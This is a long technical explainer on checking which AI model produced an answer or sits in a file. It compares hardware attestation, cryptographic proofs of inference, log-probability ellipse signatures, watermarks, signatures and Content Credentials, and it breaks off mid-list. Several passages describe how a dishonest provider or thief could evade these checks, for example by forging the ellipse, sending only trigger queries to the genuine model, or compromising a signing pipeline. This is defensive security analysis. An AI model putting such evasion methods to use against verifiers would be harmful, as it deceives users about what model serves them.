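The public demonstration is weak evidence that WCM's hardware protection works. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the demonstration runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. In a run described by the Agentic AI Foundation, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused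 it for a changed one, so the decision rule works as written. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration can't confirm those results.

Real attestation still requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical defenses. Anyone who extracts the private key from a chip can sign false reports that look genuine. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 protection covers. That exclusion matters because a dishonest provider may have physical access to the machines.

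An approved program can also be bad. A program with a function that exports the weights would still pass attestation, because attestation confirms all of the approved code, including that function. A program could also pass every check while sending difficult questions to the right model and easy ones to a cheaper model. Users need someone they trust to inspect the code.

Running the model this way adds little overhead. Zhou and colleagues cite a figure below 7% for most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU.

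### FlashProve: a proof for each answer

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *W*, a short value that works like a hash. For each prompt *x* and answer *y*, it then supplies a proof π, and the user runs

Verify(*C*, *x*, *y*, π).

Unlike the hash in Sharif's draft, this evidence can't be attached to another model's answer, because nobody can feasibly produce a valid π unless the committed weights give that answer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

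Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices, *X* and *W*, and returns *Y*. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic method for checking the result, picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

*Yr* = *X*(*Wr*).

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, while this test takes about 50 million. A wrong *Y* passes only if its error cancels out when multiplied by *r*, which is very unlikely when *r* is drawn from a large set of numbers.

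This simple test requires the user to have *W*. More advanced proof systems apply random checks to a whole computation while keeping the weights secret. The provider first commits to the intermediate steps. A hash of that commitment then determines which random checks the provider must answer, so the provider can't choose the steps to suit the checks.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype of such a system. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores:

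| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Creating proofs | About 110 tokens per second |
| Storing or sending one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

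Earlier systems were much slower. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

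The speed of 110 tokens per second applies to 24 requests processed together, which take nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 17.41 tokens per second for a single request, so one of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. That limit rules out long documents and most long conversations. The work also grows with the number of weights used per token, so a model that used all of its 400 billion weights for every token would take far more work to prove.

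FlashProve creates proofs after the model has answered, so a provider could save GPU time by proving only a random sample of its answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a cheaper model had written 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The users would have to choose the sample after receiving the answers and treat a missing proof as a failure.

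Users must also trust the verification software. Claude helped build FlashProve, and because its design choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the faster verifier on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A bug in the verifier could let it accept a false proof, and a bug in the program that creates proofs could expose information about the weights.

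The proof also doesn't give the name of the model behind *C*. A dishonest provider could commit to a cheaper model, call it by the better model's name and produce valid proofs. The publisher could prevent this by signing *C* together with the original weight files.

### Triggers and comparisons of answers

Publishers can also test an API with the secret trigger queries described earlier, although a fine-tuned or quantized copy may respond the same way as the original. If the company running the API learns the triggers, it can send only those queries to the genuine model and the rest to a different one. Ordinary users must therefore rely on a publisher that still has unused triggers.

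When the weights are public, users can instead run their own copy and compare its answers with the API's. Model equality testing, the method behind the Llama audit, sends both models the same prompts and calculates

MMD² = avg *k*(*a*, *a*′) + avg *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 avg *k*(*a*, *b*).

Here *a* and *a*′ are answers from the API, *b* and *b*′ are answers from the reference copy, and *k* measures how similar two texts are. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be near zero. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of distortion, so it missed a typical distortion about a quarter of the time. More queries would increase the power, unless the provider recognizes the test and temporarily switches to the right model.

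### The ellipse signature

Some APIs can return log-probabilities with each token of text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens at that position. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that these numbers must lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model.

The ellipse comes from the last steps of the calculation. Most language models scale their final internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. With that length set to 1 for simplicity, the vector *u* satisfies ‖*u*‖ = 1. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

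*z* = *W*(γ ⊙ *u* + β)

The vector γ stretches *u* and the vector β shifts it, the symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and *W* here is only the output layer's matrix. Together these operations turn the sphere into an ellipse.

A toy model with three words shows how the check works. Let *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂), and let the three scores be

*z*₁ = 2*u*₁, *z*₂ = −*u*₁ + *u*₂, *z*₃ = −*u*₁ − *u*₂.

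If *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 1.2, 0.2 and −1.4, which give the words probabilities of 69.3%, 25.5% and 5.2%. A verifier takes the natural logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts their average, which recovers the three scores. Since *u* has length 1, the scores must satisfy

(*z*₁/2)² + ((*z*₂ − *z*₃)/2)² = 1,

and they do, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% look similar but give about 0.40, so this model can't have produced them.

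Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last saved version before it. A single generation step is enough to run the test, and the verifier doesn't need the prompt.

### Why the ellipse is weaker than a cryptographic signature

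As with a message authentication code, anyone who can check outputs against the ellipse can also forge them. The check therefore doesn't work against a company serving public weights, which can calculate the ellipse and adjust another model's probabilities to fit. Finlayson and colleagues propose it for closed models, with a trusted third party holding the ellipse. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse.

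An outsider can still reconstruct a closed model's ellipse from enough outputs. If the model's internal vector has *d* entries, this takes about *d*²/2 outputs. The paper estimates the price of collecting them at OpenAI's September 2025 rates:

| Model | Vector size *d* | Outputs needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most about 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
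| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker must then fit an ellipse to the outputs, and the best known method takes time proportional to *d*⁶. Extrapolating from tests with *d* up to 256, the paper estimates that this would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a 70-billion-weight model.

These are large obstacles, but cryptographic signatures have a much wider safety margin. For *d* = 8,192, *d*⁶ is 2⁷⁸, while the best known non-quantum attack on ECDSA with the P-256 curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The paper doesn't rule out fitting methods that need only about *d*⁴ steps, or 2⁵² for this model, which would be easy for a data center. No one has proved that a forger has to fit the ellipse at all.

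An attacker can also save genuine log-probabilities and rearrange them to spell out a new answer. Each step would lie on the ellipse even though the model never generated the full text. A database of every genuine output would expose this, but could be impractical to keep. Another defense is to check the log-probabilities for traces of the preceding text, which may not match the rearranged answer.

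The main practical barrier is access to log-probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API returned them, and only for a few models.

### Detecting a quantized substitute

Suppose the company promises the publisher's 16-bit model but quietly serves the 4-bit version to save memory.

| Method | Main cost | Whom or what the user must trust | Would it detect the 4-bit version? |
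|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Usually under 7% overhead | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and the approved software | Yes, if the measurement or the approved software covers the exact weights |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | The cryptography, the verifier and the source of the commitment | Yes, if the commitment is to the 16-bit weights |
| Trigger queries | A few queries | The publisher that knows the triggers | Probably not, since the triggers should survive quantization |
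| Ellipse signature | Little computation, but needs log-probabilities | Whoever holds the ellipse | Only if quantization changes the last steps of the calculation |
| Model equality testing | Many queries and a reference copy | The reference copy, and that the provider doesn't recognize the test | Sometimes, if the answers differ enough |

By the formula Finlayson and colleagues give, a model's ellipse signature depends only on *W*, γ and β, although they write that changing the model's parameters erases it. A provider could quantize every earlier layer, leave those three unchanged and still produce outputs on the original ellipse. Checking the ellipse would also miss the false fact in the secretly altered copy if the edit didn't touch the last layer.

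The exact methods reject any quantized model, even when quantization hardly affects the answers. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service more loosely, as one whose answers stay within an agreed distance ε of the promised model's. That definition suits a contract about quality, but a carefully targeted edit can still pass if it keeps the average difference small.

A company could instead openly offer the 4-bit version and commit to those weights. Anthropic's speed tests used public 4-bit weights for Maverick. The proof would then show that the 4-bit model produced the answer, but linking that model to the signed 16-bit files would still take a second signature from the publisher or a rebuild like Liu and Tsai's.

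## Whether a signature and a watermark are separate authentication factors

Using a watermark as a second authentication factor would mean accepting a model only if the publisher's signature is valid and the weights contain the publisher's watermark. No scheme for model weights appears to be described as multi-factor authentication, so the combination is still a proposal. Checking the watermark would help if a thief used a stolen signing key to sign an unrelated model, but it would do almost nothing if the thief signed an altered copy of the publisher's own model, because a robust watermark survives the alteration.

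### Authentication factors for people and for models

The usual definition of an authentication factor comes from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, last updated in July 2025. NIST's *Glossary* lists three types of factor: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a device containing a private key; and something you are, such as your face. Multi-factor authentication needs at least two different types, so two passwords don't qualify.

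Mixing types of authentication factors helps because a thief usually has to steal each one in a different way. A fake login page can collect a password but not the phone in the victim's pocket. European payment rules, under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, explicitly require the elements to be independent, so that a breach of one does not make the others unreliable. Payment companies must also limit the damage if someone compromises a device, such as a phone, that handles any of the elements.

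These ideas only partly apply to a model, which can't log in. The verifier instead authenticates the claim that the model comes from a particular publisher. A person can prove who they are by responding to a fresh challenge, but a publisher signs a model once, and anyone can then copy the signature along with the files, which mirror sites depend on. NIST notes that digital signatures alone don't protect against such replay.

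A signature supports that claim with something the publisher has, its private key. A watermark is more like something the model is. Detecting one resembles a face scan, since both compare a noisy measurement with a threshold and can produce false matches and misses. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator and requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The 256-bit watermark described earlier, with its 75% threshold, has a far lower rate of chance matches.

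However, a watermark passes to every model derived from the original, including malicious ones, so a watermark check would accept those models too.

Under NIST's definition, the watermark and the signature might also be two factors of the same type, because the publisher needs a secret key to detect the watermark and so both checks depend on keys that the publisher has. Whether one break-in can defeat both checks matters more than how they are classified.

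The argument for counting the checks as separate factors has three premises:

1. They answer different questions.
2. They depend on different secrets.
3. They fail under different attacks.

### Different questions

The signature shows whether the files are unchanged and who vouches for them, while the watermark shows whether the model was derived from the publisher's model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) similarly distinguishes attestation, which can block a tampered model before it runs, from watermarks in a model's output, which help trace it afterward.

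This premise is true, but it is a weak reason to call the checks two factors. A bank card and a PIN are useful together because both test whether the account holder is present, and one can contradict the other. A watermark can contradict a signature only about whether the model originally came from this publisher, and it provides no evidence about whether someone has edited the model since.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns more generally that the benefits of two defenses don't always add up, and recommends evaluating the combination instead of each defense alone.

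### Different secrets

The signing key and a watermark's secret matrix can be unrelated numbers, so a thief can't calculate one from the other. But the same company normally holds both. In their survey of AI services, Zhou and colleagues point out that the provider implements every provenance mechanism they cover. If the company stores both secrets on one server, a single break-in exposes them.

Tying the watermark to the signing key can make both checks depend on one secret, so they are no longer separate factors. In the design by Park and colleagues, the owner derives the mark from a signature. A thief with the signing key could therefore sign a new message and embed the matching mark in any model. The binding does help in ownership disputes.

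Adding more signed records doesn't necessarily help either. For example, the links in Sharif's proposed chain all depend on the provider's root key.

A publisher that wants two independent checks should have one team embed the watermark on the training system and another team sign the finished files on a different system. Neither team should have access to the other's key.

### Different attacks

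The table compares the two checks in six situations. It assumes that the verifier knows which signer to expect.

| What happens | Publisher's signature | Robust watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a downloaded copy | Fails | Present |
| Someone honestly quantizes a copy | Fails | Usually present |
| A thief with the detection key marks an unrelated model | Fails | Present |
| A thief with the signing key signs an unrelated model | Passes | Absent |
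| A thief with the signing key signs an altered copy of the real model | Passes | Present |
| An attacker controls the pipeline that trains, marks and signs the model | Passes | Present |

Requiring a watermark as well as a signature makes a difference only in the case in the fourth row. If the publisher's weights are public, a thief can easily avoid that case by downloading the real model and fine-tuning it to behave badly, which is also much cheaper than training a model from scratch. The watermark is more useful when the weights are secret, because someone who steals the signing key may not have them.

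A watermark could also help when a thief who has stolen the signing key announces a fake new version. If the publisher embeds a different mark in each release, a fake version 2 built from version 1 will have the wrong mark. Verifiers would need to get the new detection key from a source the thief doesn't control, since the thief could sign a false detection key too.

A compromised pipeline defeats both checks, and recent attacks on ordinary software show how this can happen. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (SLSA, 2026) reports that they proposed a code change from outside the project, which a badly configured workflow ran with the project's privileges. The code planted malicious files in a shared cache. When the official release process later loaded the cache, the malicious code read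 the project's login token from memory and used it to sign the packages through Sigstore and publish them.

The resulting attestations were valid and named the right source repository and workflow. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

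Neither attack involved model weights, but a model's release process could fail in the same way. If the compromised process also embedded the watermark, a malicious model would have a valid signature and a genuine watermark. If another system had embedded the watermark earlier, checking for it would detect an unrelated model substituted for the original, but not a malicious edit to the watermarked weights.

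Better isolation would have stopped the TanStack attack. According to SLSA, a build platform that met its Level 3 requirements would have prevented one build run from poisoning another's cache and kept the signing identity out of the attacker's reach. Monitoring could also have shortened the attack, because the runs that published the packages were marked as failed.

Independent rebuilding is a better second check against this kind of compromise because the rebuilder doesn't share the original pipeline. Liu and Tsai showed that it can work for quantization, but repeating a large training run is rarely practical.

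### What each combination of results means

Together, the two checks have four possible outcomes. "Valid" here means valid for the expected publisher.

| Signature | Mark | Likely explanation | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Present | The publisher released these exact files | Use the model after the usual tests of its behavior |
| Valid | Absent | The release has no mark, the detector is wrong, or a thief signed an unrelated model | Wait, and ask the publisher through another channel whether it signed these files |
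| Missing or invalid | Present | Someone changed the publisher's model, honestly or maliciously | Treat it as a new model and find out who changed it and how |
| Missing or invalid | Absent | The model is unrelated, or it has lost its mark | Don't accept it as the publisher's model |

If the signature is valid but the watermark is absent, an entry in the transparency log doesn't prove that the publisher signed the weights, because a thief who signs with the publisher's account also creates an entry.

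Here are the results for the six copies from the earlier example:

| Copy | Signature | Mark | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Valid | Present | Use it |
| Secretly altered | Invalid | Present | Reject it, because nobody trustworthy vouches for the change |
| Quantized | Invalid | Usually present | Use it only if the verifier trusts whoever quantized and signed it, or can rebuild it |
| Fine-tuned | Invalid | Present, perhaps weaker | Use it only with a valid signature from the hospital, and only if the verifier trusts the hospital |
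| Unrelated | Invalid | Absent | Reject it |
| API | No files to check | Only queries can test it | Ask for hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof |

Only evidence about the change itself, such as the hospital's signature, can separate the altered copy from the quantized and fine-tuned ones.

Requiring the watermark doesn't change which of the five copies with files pass. Only the exact copy has a valid signature from the publisher, and it also has the watermark. A second factor matters only when someone gets a valid signature on a bad model.

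### An example with yearly probabilities

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of taking over the publisher's pipeline in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing the signing key. There is also a 5% chance that the attacker can forge the publisher's mark in an unrelated model. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the three events are independent.

If verifiers check only the signature, the chance that the attacker can get a malicious model accepted is

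1 − (1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.5%.

If they also require the watermark, the attacker needs either the pipeline or both the signing key and a forged mark. The chance for an unrelated model is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.55%.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of a pipeline compromise, *k* the chance of key theft, and *q* the chance that someone with the signing key can also pass the second check. The total risk is

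*p* + (1 − *p*)*kq*.

The table uses the same *p* and *k* throughout and changes only the second check.

| Second check | Malicious model | *q* | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% | 1.50% |
| Robust mark, keys stored separately | Unrelated | 5% | 0.55% |
| Robust mark, half of signing-key thieves also get the watermark key | Unrelated | 52.5% | 1.02% |
| Robust mark | Altered copy of the real model | 98% | 1.48% |
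| Fragile mark, keys stored separately | Altered copy of the real model | 1% | 0.51% |
| Second signature, keys stored separately | Any | 1% | 0.51% |

The robust mark removes almost two-thirds of the risk from an unrelated model, but it reduces the risk from an altered copy by only 0.02 percentage points. The 98% is the assumed chance that the mark survives the alteration. An attacker can choose the easier option, so the realistic risk for a publisher with public weights stays close to 1.5%.

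Storing the signing and watermark keys together removes much of the benefit, even against unrelated models. If every thief who got the signing key also got the watermark key, the risk would return to 1.5%.

Once the robust mark is in place, a publisher worried about unrelated models would gain more by making the pipeline safer than by improving the mark. Halving the 0.5% chance of a pipeline compromise would lower the total risk from 0.55% to 0.30%, whereas making the mark impossible to forge would lower it only to 0.50%, because the pipeline risk would remain.

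### When a fragile mark would help

A thief who edits the real model and signs it again will break a fragile mark, and can't restore it without the mark's own key. If there is a 1% chance that the thief also has that key, the yearly risk in the table falls to 0.51%.

The publisher could combine all three checks by embedding the robust mark, then the fragile mark, and then signing the files. The robust mark should survive the tiny changes needed for the fragile one, and the signature covers the files with both marks in them.

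This would work best inside one company, between a training team and the servers that run its models. The company would have to protect the key on every server that checks the watermark, because the key for a watermark like DeepiSign-G can also be used to forge it.

In this example, a second signature with a separately stored key gives the same 0.51%, and the verifier doesn't need a secret. A fragile watermark is therefore worth adding mainly when the original files are gone or users can only query the model.

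*Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a method by Szentannai and colleagues that needs no detection key. It turns a network into one that gives the same answers, but even a small edit to the new network's weights greatly changes its behavior, so users would notice that something was wrong. Quantization would probably ruin such a model too, so the method doesn't suit a publisher who wants people to adapt its weights.

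A possible compromise is a "semi-fragile" mark, which would ideally survive legitimate quantization but break when someone inserts a false fact. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) includes some such marks. But a malicious edit can be no larger than a legitimate one, as Liu and Tsai's attack on a quantized model showed, so a mark that tolerated legitimate conversions could miss it.

### Requiring both checks or accepting either

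A verifier could also accept a model that passes either check. This would let users run legitimate quantized copies, which never pass the publisher's signature check, but the verifier would also accept malicious ones.

To compare the rules, suppose the signature check wrongly fails for 0.1% of exact copies, perhaps because the signature file is missing, and the watermark detector misses 2% of honest copies, whether exact or quantized. The other figures are unchanged.

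| Rule | Yearly risk, unrelated model | Yearly risk, altered copy | Exact copies rejected | Honest quantized copies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Watermark only | 5.5% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Both required | 0.55% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Either accepted | 6.4% | 98% | 0.002% | 2% |

Accepting a model that passes either check is dangerous because anyone can download the public weights, edit them and rely on the watermark to get the result accepted, without stealing anything. A verifier should therefore never load a model based on the watermark alone.

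Requiring both checks makes false rejections more common, although the 2% figure is too high for some marks. If the detector reads the mark from the weights, it gets the same result every time it examines an exact copy. The publisher can run this test before release, so false rejections should stay close to 0.1%. Misses are harder to avoid when the detector works from a sample of the model's text.

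The computer scientist John Daugman shows in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* that adding a weak test to a strong one can increase the total number of errors. The numbers correspond to a strong test that makes 0.1% errors of each kind and a weak one that makes 1%, each tried on 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors:

| Rule | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
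| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both tests required | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Either test accepted | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |

Daugman concludes that a strong test is better alone than combined with a weaker one when each test's threshold gives equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection. But he compares total errors, which gives both kinds the same weight. A hospital might investigate 999 extra false alarms to avoid accepting 99 malicious models, while a hobbyist might not.

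Replies on a mailing list in 2005 suggested ways around the problem. Dan Geer (2005), in *Read two biometrics, get worse results*, drew a comparison with medical screening, where doctors first use a cheap test that misses few cases and then give those who test positive a more accurate one. mheyman (2005), in the same discussion, argued that Daugman's result depends on forcing a decision even when the tests disagree. A verifier who can wait for more evidence doesn't have to decide at that point.

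For models, the signature check should come first because it is quick and almost never wrong about whether the files match those that were signed. If it fails, a watermark test can suggest which publisher's model someone has changed. The verifier can then look for that publisher's original files, a record of the conversion, or a signature from whoever made the changes. If the signature passes, the watermark test can still help detect a stolen key.

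Casper and colleagues similarly describe provenance methods as tools for finding out what a model is and how someone has modified it since release. A robust watermark can help identify the model but reveals little about the modifications.

### Who should hold the detection key

If every downloader has to check the watermark, every downloader needs either the detection key or access to a service that has it. This requirement is a serious problem for the proposal because publishing the key can make the mark easy to forge and remove.

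In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, anyone who has the secret matrix can train the mark out of a model, and could also train it into an unrelated one. In the yearly example, *q* would then rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and the combined check would be no better than the signature alone.

The hash that Yao and colleagues use to guard against invented keys can't stop someone who has the real key from embedding the real mark in another model.

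Marks in text have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues give this score for KGW, the method that makes a secret "green" part of the vocabulary more likely:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Here *g* is the number of green tokens in a text of *T* tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each position. If γ is 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 75 would score about 4.1, and a score that high would occur by chance only a few times in 100,000. A company that knew the green lists could make any model prefer those tokens, so a cheaper model behind an API could appear to have the publisher's mark. Zhou and colleagues add that attackers can forge or remove text marks just by querying a marked API.

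Keeping the key secret avoids these problems, but users then have to trust whoever holds it. In Park and colleagues' system, the owner supervises the mark's extraction and may show outsiders only the procedure and the logs. An intruder who controlled the owner's systems could presumably fake those logs as well. Li and colleagues instead give the task to a verification authority, which then knows the watermark and has to keep it safe.

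Even if a public detection service answered only yes or no, attackers could learn from the answers. They could keep changing a stolen model until the service no longer found the mark, or keep changing an unrelated model until the service found the mark in it. Login systems limit such guessing. For example, NIST requires a biometric system to impose a delay after five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as photographs. A detection service could set a similar limit, but an attacker could open more accounts and submit a slightly different model from each.

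Adi and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs for ownership disputes. In principle, these proofs could also let users check for the mark without learning the key. Park and colleagues plan to use such proofs for extraction. Neither proposal is a tool that people can use today to check a large language model before loading it.

More simply, an independent organization could hold the detection key, test each release once and publish a signed report listing the hashes of the files it tested. Users could check the report's signature and compare the hashes without learning anything about the watermark. SLSA describes a similar arrangement for software, in which a trusted verifier examines several kinds of evidence and publishes one signed summary.

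The report would be an independent check if the organization used its own signing key and received the detection key directly from the team that embedded the mark. Someone who stole the publisher's signing key couldn't produce the report. But users would be relying on a second signature, and the watermark would be only one of the tests the organization ran before signing. The organization could also compare the files with hashes recorded at the end of training, which would reveal an altered copy that still had the mark.

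## Evidence from images, video and text that carry signatures and watermarks

Publishers of photos and videos already combine signed metadata with watermarks. Digimarc, which sells watermarking technology, describes the watermark as a "multifactor authentication layer" in its video *Strengthening C2PA Content Credentials with Digital Watermarks*. In practice, though, the watermark mostly serves to recover signed metadata that has gone missing.

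### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are the media version of the C2PA manifests described earlier for model files. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a manifest recording how the file was made, adds a hash of the file, and signs the result. According to C2PA (2025), a validator checks only that this record is well formed and free from tampering, not that it is true.

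The manifest is easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the things that strip it from a file (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a missing manifest as no evidence either way). To make the record last longer, software can add two more layers, as Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains:

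1. The software embeds a watermark in the picture. It contains a short identifier and shows where to find a stored copy of the manifest.
2. The software computes a fingerprint, a short description of the picture's appearance that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture.
3. It adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, signs everything, and stores one copy in the file and another online.

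If the manifest is missing, a verifier reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the stored copy, compares the fingerprint with the picture and checks the signature. The fingerprint exposes a watermark copied from another picture, because the identifier leads to a manifest for a picture that looks different. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* notes that the signature also covers the fingerprint, so a forger can't simply replace it. However, the comparison is approximate, so a small edit can pass.

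According to Digimarc, version 2.1 of the C2PA standard added a common way to record which watermark a file contains, a list of supported watermarking methods, and a web interface for fetching manifests.

### Valid signatures that contradict the watermark

Verifiers normally check the signature and the watermark separately, so both checks can pass even when the two contradict each other about a picture's origin. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "Integrity Clash". For example, someone can open an image watermarked as AI-generated in an editing program and export it with a manifest that lists only the editing. The signature is valid because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made the picture.

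The team generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded a 256-bit watermark in each using Meta's Pixel Seal. They then signed each image twice, once with an accurate manifest that named the image generator and marked the picture as AI-generated, and once with a misleading manifest that named a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin.

Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool, labeled the same picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. Its only warning was about an unrecognized certificate issuer, which appeared because the team had signed with its own certificate. The watermark also survived JPEG compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot. At least 90% of its bits were correct in every image, above the 75% threshold for detection.

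Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both layers together. Their four outcomes resemble those in the earlier table for models, except that a valid manifest with a watermark counts as a contradiction if the manifest doesn't disclose the use of AI. This rule correctly classified all 3,500 test images (seven versions each of 500 images). They also suggest that editing programs check for an existing watermark before signing.

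The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the team controlled the signing, the watermark and the detector, and the test included no genuine photographs and no attempt to remove the watermark. A forger could remove the watermark before signing, which would leave nothing to contradict the manifest, or copy an AI watermark onto a real photograph, which could make the photographer's accurate manifest look false.

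### Microsoft's 60 combinations of results

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examined how the three layers work together. The report comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. It lists 60 possible combinations of results from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint, and rates 20 of them as high confidence:

| What the verifier finds | High-confidence combinations |
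|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | 16 |
| No usable manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 |

In five of the 16 combinations in the first row, the detector finds no watermark. The report's procedure stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest that matches the file, so it would pass a misleading manifest like those Nemecek and colleagues made if the signer had a trusted certificate. "High confidence" here means only that the file and the record have not changed since they were signed, so the record could still be false.

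The watermark is therefore not a second authentication factor in this procedure, because a picture can pass without one and a watermark alone is not enough to pass. In the four combinations where the watermark helps, the picture must still match the hash exactly. A searchable index of hashes could find the same manifest, although the watermark also identifies whose index to search.

After a screenshot, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The report recommends keeping such low-confidence results from the general public and giving them to forensic investigators.

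One reason is what the report calls a reversal attack, in which an attacker takes a genuine news photo and uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail. The tool correctly adds a manifest and a watermark. A website that reads only the watermark then labels the photo as AI-generated, which helps the attacker dismiss a real event as fake. The full manifest can show the original picture and the edited area, so viewers can judge how much the edit matters.

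### When the signing system fails

A second check matters most when a false picture carries a valid signature, which has already happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy.

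If the image generator had added a watermark, a joint check could have exposed the picture. It wouldn't have helped with the other problems that Golaszewski and colleagues found:

- Attackers can replace the trusted timestamp on a signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location data outside the signed part of the file, so anyone could change it.
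- An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

Model publishers could have similar problems, because people may use a model for years and OMS lets signers leave files out of the manifest.

### PP-Mark: a watermark with a proof

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, connect the watermark to the exact image more tightly and let anyone check it without the secret key. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. PP-Mark hides its watermark in that noise:

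1. The generator hashes the prompt, the model's name, the random seed and the image size to get *c*. With its secret key *k*, it then computes *b* = H(*c* ‖ *k*).
2. The value *b* determines a list of random numbers *g*ᵢ and a pattern of signs *s*ᵢ, each +1 or −1. The starting noise is *z*ᵢ = (*g*ᵢ + α*s*ᵢ) / √(1 + α²), with α = 4.
3. The generator makes the picture and commits to 1,000 positions of the noise in a Merkle tree. A hash that depends on the picture's pixels selects 32 of these positions.
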